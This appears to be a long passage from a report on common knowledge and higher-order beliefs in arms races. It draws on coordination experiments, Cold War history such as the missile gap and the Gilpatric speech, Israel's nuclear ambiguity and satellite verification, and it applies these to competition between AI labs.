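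Most players still chose sensibly, given what the others did. Suppose that nearly everyone who arrives at 8:30 goes to the canteen, and half of those who arrive at 8:50 do. Someone who arrives at 8:40 has about a 75% chance of finding her colleague there. Under the paper's scoring formula, going to the canteen costs her about 84 cents on average if she says she is only slightly certain, while going to the office costs at least $1.39. Even a player who understood the whole argument would do better in the canteen, unless she expected her colleague to have understood it too. This supports Lederman's view that the paradoxes depend on common knowledge of rationality, which these players did not have.

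The mismatches also occurred mostly near the 9:00 boundary. Two labs might agree to slow down whenever their models are dangerous enough, with each judging the danger for itself. They would probably both slow down when the danger was extreme, but when it was close to the agreed level, one might slow down while the other raced, even though both believed they understood each other.

### Judging what others know

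De Freitas and colleagues asked whether people who see a public event infer the long chain of beliefs that it justifies. In one version of a story, Edward and his neighbour Sally both see a car crash in front of them. In another, Sally hears about the crash from her roommate, who adds that Edward saw it, and Edward doesn't know that she has heard. Both people know about the crash in each version, but it is common knowledge only in the first.

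Participants rated how certain they were that the characters held various beliefs. When the crash was public, participants were 88% certain on average that the characters knew about it. They were 76% certain of beliefs with two levels of "she knows that he knows", 74% certain with four levels and 73% with six. Ratings for these nested beliefs were much lower when the characters had not seen the crash together.

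Nobody can keep track of 18 levels of belief, so De Freitas and colleagues tested such beliefs indirectly. Participants chose between a commentator who thought beliefs that deep were justified, one who thought they were not, and one who thought it was impossible to know. For public events, 63% sided with the first commentator. When one character had learned of the event secretly, 23% still did, although the story gave no grounds for such beliefs. A second study used animated videos instead of written stories and gave similar results.

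This fits Lewis's account, in which common knowledge consists of reasons to believe rather than actual beliefs. But the participants were judging fictional characters and risked nothing by being wrong.

### Why the results differ

The results of the currency game and the hot dog game seem to conflict on how much public information matters. In the currency game, the experimenters read the rules aloud, so even students with private readings knew that everyone else had a reading close to the truth. They could also learn from round to round how the others behaved. In the hot dog game, a baker with no news about the butcher had no reason to think the butcher knew the price. Public information therefore probably matters most when a rival might be unaware of a fact, and less when both sides have similar evidence and a record of each other's choices.

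Across the experiments, people respond to whether an event is public but pay little attention to how many levels of knowledge a private message gives them. The hot dog game and the stories about Edward and Sally show that people can often tell mutual from common knowledge. They appear unable to in the canteen game, but that game has no public announcement. It tests whether people notice that a few levels of knowledge fall short of common knowledge, and most do not. An extra level made little difference in the hot dog game either.

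Results still differ on how readily people act on mutual knowledge. Just under half did so in the hot dog game, compared with about 90% of those who arrived at 8:40 in the canteen game, where a mismatch could cost almost the whole bonus. The size of the penalties can't explain the difference, because it should have made the canteen players more cautious. The difference may come from the stories used in the games, because a messenger who reports what the butcher knows draws attention to gaps in knowledge, while 8:40 just sounds early enough for coffee.

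Lab leaders probably share the limits on reasoning found in these experiments. They may well start a race because they doubt that a rival has understood a warning at all, or relax because they wrongly assume that it has. Lacking the ninth level of knowledge about a rival is unlikely to make them start one.

The experiments are a poor guide to the size of any effect on real labs, because losing a $10 bonus is very different from losing a company or a war. The evidence on how stakes affect behaviour is mixed. In the currency game, the payoffs and the number of players B needed explained 82% of the variation in thresholds, while in the canteen game people learned little from huge penalties. The experimenters also ruled out things that lab leaders can do, such as talking to each other, hiring people who know the rival and spending months checking what it is doing. However, lab leaders can't practise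 on 160 rounds of the real decision.

### What each superpower thought the other wanted

None of these experiments involved people who had reason to fear each other. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, looked for higher-order beliefs in the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. He surveyed the US Senate, collected answers from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed statements by politicians on both sides.

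Plous concluded that the arms race might be less a prisoner's dilemma than a "perceptual dilemma", in which both sides most want mutual disarmament but each thinks the other would rather be the only one armed. It was an error about what the rival wanted, unlike the missile gap, which was an error about how many missiles it had. With the payoffs from the two games at the start, the dilemma looks like this:

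| Outcome for a country | Its actual payoff | What its rival thinks its payoff is |
|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 4 | 3 |
| It alone is armed | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 1 |
| It alone disarms | 0 | 0 |

The actual payoffs are those of a stag hunt, so each country would disarm if it expected the other to. But each thinks the other is in a prisoner's dilemma and will arm whatever happens, so it arms too, and neither discovers its mistake.

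It is less certain that the superpowers were in this position. Politicians have good reason to say they prefer disarmament, whether in public or, like the senators, to a researcher. The evidence on Soviet preferences is weaker still, because the respondents were not Soviet leaders. If both sides exaggerated their wish to disarm, their suspicions of each other may have been accurate.

In a later experiment, Plous (1987) compared the strategy of matching the other player's choices from the start with that of cooperating unconditionally at first and then matching. Cooperating first increased cooperation more in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. This makes sense, because a player who wrongly thinks the rival is hostile can learn from an unexpected concession, while a player in a real prisoner's dilemma gains only a chance to exploit it. Plous returned to the comparison in *The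 Nuclear Arms Race* (1993).

A lab that wants to know whether it is in a perceptual dilemma could therefore make a small concession and see how its rival responds. The concession would have to be visible and large enough that a lab bent on racing would not make it, but small enough that the lab could absorb the loss if its rival ignored it.

### Surveys about AI

No published survey appears to have asked staff at AI developers, or the American and Chinese publics, what they think the other side believes about racing. Existing surveys ask people for their own views, which is not enough to detect a perceptual dilemma.

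Which country is ahead in AI is far from mutual knowledge among the American public. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports that in June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. At most one of these answers is right and none drew a majority, so most Americans cannot know which country is ahead, let alone know that others know it. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) describes a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries in which most saw China ahead in capability.

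Pollsters have also asked about slowing AI development. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, students at two elite Chinese universities leaned against a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems.

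The question doesn't show that Chinese students would rather race. A student might oppose a pause because she thinks the danger is small or because she expects American companies to cheat, and only the second reason depends on a belief about the rival. Similarly, the American poll doesn't show how many people would accept slowing down if they were confident that China would too.

The nearest thing to evidence about higher-order beliefs comes from interviews with AI researchers in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A professor from China said that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented" and wanted to make money rather than take over the world. Participants who knew Chinese research communities also reported widespread doubt there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. These are impressions of other people's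 beliefs from a few people who know China well, and they don't show what the heads of American labs think Chinese labs believe. If the heads of American labs wrongly thought that Chinese labs were racing towards an intelligence explosion, they might race in response.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) distinguishes what people believe from what they think others believe. Researchers could apply the same distinction to AI by asking staff at each lab whether they would support slowing down if their rivals did, and what share of their rivals' staff they think would say yes. If most said yes but expected most of their rivals to say no, the labs would have a perceptual dilemma.

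Telling people that others share their views might not be enough to make them act. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes research based on surveys of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. People often underestimated how much others supported climate action, but overestimated how much others did. For AI labs, overestimating what others do could matter as much as underestimating their support, because a rival whose staff favour slowing down may not have slowed.

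### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing exercises resemble the actual situation more closely, but they give researchers much less control. In Intelligence Rising, two teams play governments and two play technology companies, all trying to develop radically transformative AI, the most advanced technology in the game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players.

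In each turn, every team divides its research effort and chooses up to two other actions, such as passing a new law or spying. Teams commit to their choices before they see anyone else's. They can also keep a choice secret, and the facilitator then works out the result privately. So a team may know that its rivals are doing research without knowing what kind or how far they have got.

Players responded to secrecy largely by spying. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in the games. Companies generally raced each other, and they emphasised safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. Teams usually cooperated only after a government stepped in, for example by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. Even when teams had agreed to slow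 down and focus on safety, trust was hard to establish and deception was common.

The games often ended with several teams reaching the most advanced AI at the same time. In others, the players split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. A team that learns of a rival's lead so late has little time to catch up through research, which may be one reason players turned to force. In the race models in earlier sections, laggards can only race, slow down or stop. If a laggard can also attack, a leader that hides its progress until the last moment may be in more danger than one whose rivals learn of its progress early enough to negotiate.

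In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and four games were for AI companies. Most players were already interested in AI risk, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about an AI catastrophe. Such players may be quicker than real executives to see a rival's AI as a threat to the world.

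The facilitators strongly influenced the games because they decided whether a theft or an attack succeeded. Three of them, who had also helped design the game, supplied the paper's evidence from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Players knew that a military strike would kill nobody and that the game would end in a few hours, so they had little reason to protect a relationship with a rival. The frequency of attacks in the games is therefore no guide to how likely a real attack is.

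Role-play is better at revealing moves that a simpler model leaves out, such as stealing a rival's model while promising to slow down. It could also test the effect of common knowledge directly. Facilitators could give the same report on a rival's capabilities to some groups in private messages and to others in a joint announcement, then compare how often each set of groups races. In the 43 games, teams chose what to hide, so those that kept secrets may already have been determined to race.

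## Arms races built on wrong beliefs about the rival

In two arms races, the United States kept building weapons after its officials discovered that they had overestimated the rival, which was far behind. During the Second World War, it raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. In the 1950s, it raced to keep up with Soviet bombers and then with Soviet missiles.

### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped to write. It warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be working on a uranium bomb. The same fear led many physicists, including some refugees from the Nazis, to join the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb first.

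In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the race model that allows for luck, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) suggest that the United States put development of the atomic bomb ahead of safety partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. They describe Edward Teller's worry that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but Teller and some colleagues went on worrying until after the first test.

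Germany had made little progress towards a bomb. In 1942 its army concluded that one could not be ready in time to affect the war, and the work shrank to small-scale research on a reactor. By early 1944 British intelligence had worked this out, but Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof. He got it in late November, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left there and saw that the Germans did not even have a working reactor.

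Goudsmit's finding went to Groves and a few senior officials, and most of the scientists at Los Alamos heard nothing official. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, learned from the head of the British team there that Germany had given up, and he left in December 1944. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project for that reason. He agreed to tell his colleagues that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so they did not learn from his departure that one of them thought the race was over.

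Telling everyone might not have stopped the work. Germany's public surrender in May 1945 made it common knowledge at Los Alamos that there would be no German bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder than in the months that followed. They tested a bomb ten weeks after the surrender. At the project's Chicago laboratory, about 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition against using the bomb unless Japan had first refused published surrender terms, but by then the weapon was almost finished.

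The project had acquired other purposes. Two months before Goudsmit reached Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Groves testified in 1954 that from about two weeks after he took charge, he had regarded the Soviet Union as the real enemy. Rotblat recalled that the reason colleagues most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work.

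The German scientists were wrong about the race too, because they assumed they were ahead of the Americans. In August 1945 the British were holding ten of them in a country house, where hidden microphones recorded their disbelief at the news of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had been racing a country that had largely dropped out and did not know how far behind it was, so the Manhattan Project was not part of a spiral of mutual suspicion.

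### From bombers to missiles

The Soviet Union, by contrast, encouraged its rival's mistake. At an air display near Moscow on 13 July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers, which seemed able to reach the United States, in formations of ten, nine and nine. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft had apparently flown past more than once. The journalist Fred Kaplan treats this as an unconfirmed theory in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study. Either way, US Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many Bisons as had appeared. The official estimate for 1956 was that the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to attack the United States within four or five years, but it built fewer than 100 Bisons.

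CIA economists found the error by studying the bombers' tail numbers. The Air Force thought that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten, but the tail numbers in photographs ended only in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34. The factory was evidently building five at a time, so its output was probably half what the Air Force had assumed.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the analysts dropped their bomber forecast. A month later they predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence had essentially crossed out "bombers" and written in "ICBMs". It had assumed all along that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack, which would take about 500 weapons. The missile gap was an error about numbers,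 but it came from this belief about what the rival wanted, which the analysts had kept even after evidence about bomber production led them to correct their bomber numbers.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, helped sustain the belief. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June. There was already reason to doubt it. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile, complained to the CIA that it was undercounting Soviet missile tests. The agency had counted only six. Lanphier argued that a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use, so a count of six was inconsistent with the forecast of 500 missiles. He concluded that the CIA had missed some tests, but the forecast was wrong.

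Proving that missiles do not exist is difficult. A CIA analyst calculated that a large Soviet missile programme might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, but there was no sign of them. Officers of Strategic Air Command, the US Air Force's nuclear bomber force, replied that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and monasteries. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960, ending the flights. That August, the first fully successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined.

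The table shows how many ICBM launchers the American agencies thought the Soviet Union had, or would have, in 1961. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 figures from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Army and Navy | Air Force |
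|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 |

Later analysis put the actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 at four. The first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few and wait for a better one. Once the analysts understood this, their forecasts improved too. In September 1961 they expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and there were 91.

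Each service's estimate also supported its case for funding. The Air Force, which wanted thousands of missiles of its own, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The low figures were the closest to the truth, but Kaplan reports that few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took them seriously, partly because the motive behind them was so obvious.

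### Who knew that the gap was false?

President Dwight Eisenhower doubted the missile gap existed, because an aide had shown him how the bomber gap had grown out of bad assumptions. But he could not share his best evidence, since nobody in Congress knew about the U-2 spy plane. When Senator Stuart Symington told him in 1958 that the intelligence agencies were misleading him, Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything. Symington and his allies knew only the Air Force's figures and concluded that officials who denied the gap were fools or liars. Strategists at RAND, which then worked mainly for the Air Force, also saw only its estimates. They thought it was cautious to test their conclusions against an attack by 150 missiles, because they didn't know that some agencies expected only 50.

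John F. Kennedy made the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in missiles, an issue in his 1960 election campaign. Within about two months of his taking office, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, had concluded that the United States was ahead. Gilpatric told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that McNamara had embarrassed the White House by saying so at an informal meeting with reporters.

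The United States got better evidence that spring and summer. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing, and satellite photographs showed that suspected missile sites were empty or unfinished. In *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61*, Cabell (1961) sent Kennedy the CIA's view that Moscow was conducting its foreign policy from a weaker position than it had implied.

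By September 1961, then, both governments knew that the United States was ahead. Washington also knew that Moscow knew it, because Soviet leaders could count their own missiles. Khrushchev's difficulty was that he could not be sure what Washington knew:

| | Did Washington know it was ahead? | Did Moscow know that Washington knew? |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | No, though Eisenhower doubted the gap | No |
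| September 1961 | Yes | It had hints |
| After Gilpatric's speech | Yes | Yes, and Washington knew this too |

The hints were strong. Khrushchev knew that American planes had been photographing his country. On 25 September, four days after the new estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop reported in the Washington Post that the estimated maximum number of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to well under 50. Alsop had been a leading believer in the missile gap, which made his change of mind more convincing, but he did not speak for the government. When a reporter asked Kennedy on 11 October whether he had done enough to convince Moscow of American resolve, Kennedy listed American improvements and did not mention Soviet strength. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, publishing the new figures risked making the Soviet Union hurry to catch up and showing it how good American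 intelligence had become.

### The speech at Hot Springs

On 21 October 1961, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric told business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union (*Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense*, 1961). He said that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. The long excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength* include American figures, such as 600 heavy bombers, but no count of Soviet missiles. Gilpatric revealed Washington's conclusion but not how it knew, saying only that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to believe Soviet boasts (Realtime1960s, *Kennedy Spokesman*).

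Moscow had good reason to treat the speech as official. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric recalled that Kennedy had read the speech in advance, his national security adviser had written parts of it, and the secretary of state had made changes. It was meant to show Khrushchev, who was trying to force Western troops out of West Berlin, that the United States would meet any threat to the city. It was also meant to persuade America's allies to strengthen their non-nuclear forces. Gilpatric went straight to Europe afterward, where he found that having made the figures public helped him with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers.

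A private message could have told Khrushchev that he was no longer fooling Kennedy, but it would have left him free to keep trying to fool everyone else. The public speech prevented this. Two days later the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, answered it in public, so Washington could be sure that Moscow had heard it. American superiority was now about as close to common knowledge as anything between the two governments could be.

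The speech told Khrushchev nothing new about his own missiles, just as the cook's announcement told the messy diners nothing new. But unlike the cook, Gilpatric also made a threat. He warned that an attack on the United States would be an act of self-destruction, and he promised more American weapons. If Soviet policy changed afterwards, the reason could have been the threat or the weapons, rather than Khrushchev's knowledge that Washington knew the truth about his missiles.

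Gilpatric's speech also did not cause everything that soon followed it. On 17 October, Khrushchev had already withdrawn his latest deadline on Berlin. On 30 October, the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested, but Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke, and the CIA had suggested in September that he might stage something similar to strengthen his country's image.

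### Did exposing the bluff lead to Cuba?

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. According to Weapons and Warfare, the plan called for 40 launchers, 24 for missiles that could reach New York or Dallas and 16 for missiles that could reach almost all of the United States. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers that summer, so the deployment would have roughly doubled the number of land-based missiles it could fire at American cities. The September 1961 estimate also put the Soviet Union's medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300. Those missiles could hit Europe but not America from Soviet territory. Moving a few dozen of them to Cuba was a quick substitute for the ICBMs that Khrushchev could no longer pretend to have.

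The best argument that the Gilpatric speech pushed Khrushchev towards putting missiles in Cuba is that he had less need of real missiles while his bluff worked. According to lecture notes from UC San Diego, he also blamed American firmness over Berlin on America's confidence in its military superiority. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked on the speech, later accepted some responsibility for the Cuban missile crisis. The description of *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961* (Ellsberg, 2022) quotes his phrase "greasing the skids" towards the crisis.

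The speech could also have frightened Soviet leaders in a way that their own weakness had not. A small missile force is much safer if the enemy doesn't know how small it is or where to find it. Once Soviet leaders realised that the Americans could count and locate their missiles, they began to fear a disarming first strike. This fear depended on a higher-order belief, their belief about how much the Americans knew.

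The speech alone probably doesn't explain Khrushchev's decision, which came seven months later. During those months the United States was adding missiles, which would have worried him even if no one had talked about them. He also had reasons unrelated to the missile gap. In April 1961 the United States had backed a failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, then begun a secret campaign against Fidel Castro's government called Operation Mongoose. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, traces the crisis partly to this harassment. In his memoirs, Khrushchev mentioned both protecting Cuba and evening up the balance of power.

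Khrushchev also resented the American missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet border. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* lists the myth of the missile gap as one reason the United States had put missiles in Europe. If those missiles helped to provoke Khrushchev, both the false belief and its correction contributed to the crisis. The speech probably made the Cuban plan more attractive, because Khrushchev could no longer take the easier option of bluffing. But the American build-up and the threat to Cuba might have been enough to make him act without the speech.

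Keeping knowledge private was useful for one week of the Cuban Missile Crisis. From 16 to 22 October 1962, Kennedy's advisers knew about the missile sites, and Khrushchev did not know that they knew. Prologue Magazine calls this their one great advantage. They used the time to compare a blockade with air strikes and an invasion, and chose the blockade. If Kennedy had announced the discovery at once, he would have had to choose his response in public and much faster.

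### Why the United States kept building

In the speech declaring the United States ahead, Gilpatric also promised faster deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and more capacity to produce Minuteman, the new American ICBM. The Air Force first wanted several thousand Minutemen, then asked for 2,000. McNamara recommended 1,000, and the United States had deployed them all by 1967. It had ordered them to counter the Soviet Union, which had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963.

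Part of the explanation is that the Air Force was also competing with the US Navy, and news about Soviet missiles was not going to end that contest. Gilpatric thought the Air Force pressed so hard for Minuteman because it saw the Navy getting ahead with Polaris. When Kennedy sent his labour secretary to settle strikes at missile sites, Air Force officers persuaded the secretary to tell the president that McNamara was wrong about the numbers. Kennedy ignored the advice.

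The case for more missiles had also stopped depending on a gap. In an influential 1959 article, Albert Wohlstetter of RAND argued for judging American forces by how many weapons would survive a surprise attack, not by which side had more. Someone who accepted this could want hundreds of well-protected missiles even if the Soviet Union had very few. In September 1961, intelligence analysts also still thought that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. They were right, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

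The corrected estimate may still have made a difference. McNamara would have found it harder to refuse the other 1,000 Minutemen if he had believed that the Soviet Union already had 200 missiles. But he was also trying to hold down the cost of a single weapon, and Gilpatric's account does not separate the two motives.

Two cases cannot show how often a corrected belief slows a race. Both are famous because the United States went on to build enormous weapons programmes. Far fewer historians would have studied a project that officials quietly cancelled after finding that a rival was no threat. The cases do show that a programme started out of fear of a rival can continue without that fear. An AI lab that learned its competitors were far behind would still have investors to satisfy and researchers who wanted to see whether the next model worked.

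The labs might also find it harder than Cold War analysts did to learn the truth about their rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Missile launchers stood in the open, and satellites found them so reliably that later arms treaties relied on satellites for verification. Even so, American analysts took nearly four years, from November 1957 to September 1961, to establish that the Soviet Union would not soon have the 500 missiles they had predicted.

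## Weapons known but unacknowledged, and arms control by shared observation

The Gilpatric speech made public a fact that both superpowers already knew, and Moscow had to respond. Israel has never announced that it has nuclear weapons, which has spared its neighbours the same pressure to respond. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union promised in a 1972 treaty not to obstruct each other's view of their missiles.

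### Israel's undeclared bomb

By January 1965 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, was nearly certain that Israel had begun a nuclear weapons project. *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (Cohen, 2020) describes the record of a meeting where he told American diplomats this. In July 1969, as national security adviser, he told President Richard Nixon that Israel would probably have 24 to 30 French missiles by the end of 1970, ten of them with nuclear warheads, according to The Washington Times (2009).

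The timing was awkward because the United States was trying to bring the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty into force, and it was still uncertain whether enough countries would ratify it (Cohen and Burr, *Israel crosses the threshold*, 2006). Paul Warnke, a senior Defense Department official, called Israel's programme "the single most dangerous phenomenon" in the region (Burr and Cohen, *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*, 2014). Most senior officials shared his alarm, but Nixon overruled them and decided that Washington could live with an undeclared Israeli bomb (National Security Archive, *Israel Crosses the Threshold*, 2006).

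Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, met President Nixon in September 1969. No single document records what they agreed. Historians, above all Avner Cohen, have pieced together an understanding under which Israel would neither test nor announce a bomb, and the United States would stop pressing it to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American inspectors also stopped visiting the Israeli reactor at Dimona.

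The understanding depended on a peculiar use of the word "introduce." Israel had long promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told Warnke that a weapon nobody had tested or publicly acknowledged had not been introduced. Warnke thought that having the weapon was enough to introduce it. Kissinger came closer to Rabin's view in his July memorandum, which suggested that the United States needed, at a minimum, to keep Israel's possession from becoming an established international fact.

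Israel's silence left Arab governments, which already suspected that it had nuclear weapons, free to do nothing. An Egyptian president who privately believed Israel had the bomb could treat it as a rumour. If Israel had announced or tested one, his generals and the public would have known that he knew, and might have taken inaction for weakness. The Soviet Union, Egypt's main arms supplier, would also have found it harder to refuse Egypt some kind of nuclear protection.

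India and Pakistan show what can happen when such a silence ends. For about a decade, each believed that the other could build nuclear weapons. India tested several in May 1998. The tests revealed little about India's abilities that Pakistan had not already suspected, but Pakistan's government was under heavy pressure at home and tested its own weapons 17 days after the first Indian explosions.

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave photographs of the plant to the Sunday Times. Since then almost anyone who follows the subject has known about Israel's bomb and known that others know. Yet The Jerusalem Post's *Nixon papers show US alarm over Israel's nuclear program* reports that Israel still officially neither confirms nor denies having it. The policy can therefore work even when the bomb is close to common knowledge. Israel withholds an official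 statement that other governments would have to answer.

It is hard to say how much restraint this silence has produced. Egypt ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981, and no Arab state has built a bomb. Silence may have helped Egypt to hold back, but so may its 1979 peace with Israel. Silence did not stop the governments most determined to respond. Iraq, Libya and Syria all worked secretly on nuclear programmes, and Israeli aircraft destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

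### What the silence costs

A government that does not admit to having weapons cannot negotiate limits on them, declare how many it has or let inspectors count them. Egypt has campaigned since 1974 for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, but Israel's policy makes it difficult even to discuss what Israel would give up. An unwritten understanding is also hard for outsiders to check.

The silence also makes Israel's government less accountable. Israelis cannot openly debate how many weapons the country needs or who may order their use, and Vanunu spent 18 years in prison for revealing details of the program. Cohen, who documented the policy, has come to criticize it for this reason.

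The objection about accountability is the stronger of the two. Acknowledgement is necessary for a treaty but may not make one more likely. India and Pakistan have acknowledged their weapons since 1998 and still have no agreement limiting how many they build.

### National technical means

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements. The Interim Agreement, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against them. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each country would check on the other using its own "national technical means". Neither agreement defined this phrase, which chiefly meant photographic satellites.

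In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, each country also promised not to interfere with the other's technical means and not to deliberately conceal anything in a way that impeded verification. The Interim Agreement, whose text is in a collection from the Aerospace Corporation (2021), contains the same promises and specifies that neither country had to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices.

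The ban on concealment made satellites more useful. Suppose satellites detect an illegal missile silo 90% of the time if it is in the open. If the builder covers the site, they detect the silo only 10% of the time but the cover 80% of the time. Without the ban, a builder who covers the site runs a 10% risk of exposure. The ban makes the cover itself a violation, which raises the risk to at least 80%.

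The rule could also apply to innocent behaviour. The United States put shelters over some of its Minuteman silos while crews worked on them, and the Soviet Union complained that the shelters blocked its view. In 1977 the United States made them about half as large. The agreements had created a Standing Consultative Commission, where either country could raise such suspicions instead of keeping them private until they destroyed the agreement.

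By signing, each government showed the other that it expected and accepted being observed. Yet the United States would not tell the public that it had photographic satellites. Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, traces this secrecy to President Kennedy, who feared that the Soviet Union, having shot down a U-2, would be tempted to attack satellites too, especially if the United States admitted to spying from space.

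In June 1972 Defence Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to acknowledge the satellites to reassure Congress that the United States could catch cheating. He noted that their existence was already widely known. Kissinger refused. Two years later the director of the CIA, William Colby, complained that officials who answered questions about verification had to break the secrecy rules or appear evasive. President Jimmy Carter acknowledged the satellites on 1 October 1978, when he needed public support for a second SALT treaty.

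The CIA's *Reactions to the President's Acknowledgment of the Fact of Satellite Photoreconnaissance* (1978) records no adverse Soviet reaction, though a Soviet official warned that other countries might be sensitive about the subject. Many Americans still doubted that satellites could verify a treaty. Their government had now confirmed that the satellites existed, but not how much they could see. For the previous six years, the satellites' existence had been something close to common knowledge between the two governments, and both had relied on it while the US government would not confirm it to its own citizens, which shows that rivals can acknowledge something to each other without acknowledging it publicly.

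Satellites could show how many silos and submarines a country had but not how many warheads were inside each missile. SALT I therefore limited launchers rather than warheads, and both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile. A government may also see a violation and do little about it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), whose paper is sharply critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

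Shared observation was also not the only reason for the agreements. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the Nixon administration pursued several aims with the ABM Treaty, including gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. Observation can make such a bargain enforceable even when both countries want it for other reasons.

### When inspectors learn too much

Countries seldom let in enough inspectors to prevent cheating, though doing so could presumably make any arms control agreement safe. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

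In their model, country B may secretly try to arm, and country A may respond with an arms race or an attack. To prevent this, A can offer B a better share of whatever they are disputing if B does not arm. The deal works only if A is likely enough to catch B cheating and does not learn so much about B that it would rather exploit B's weaknesses than keep the deal.

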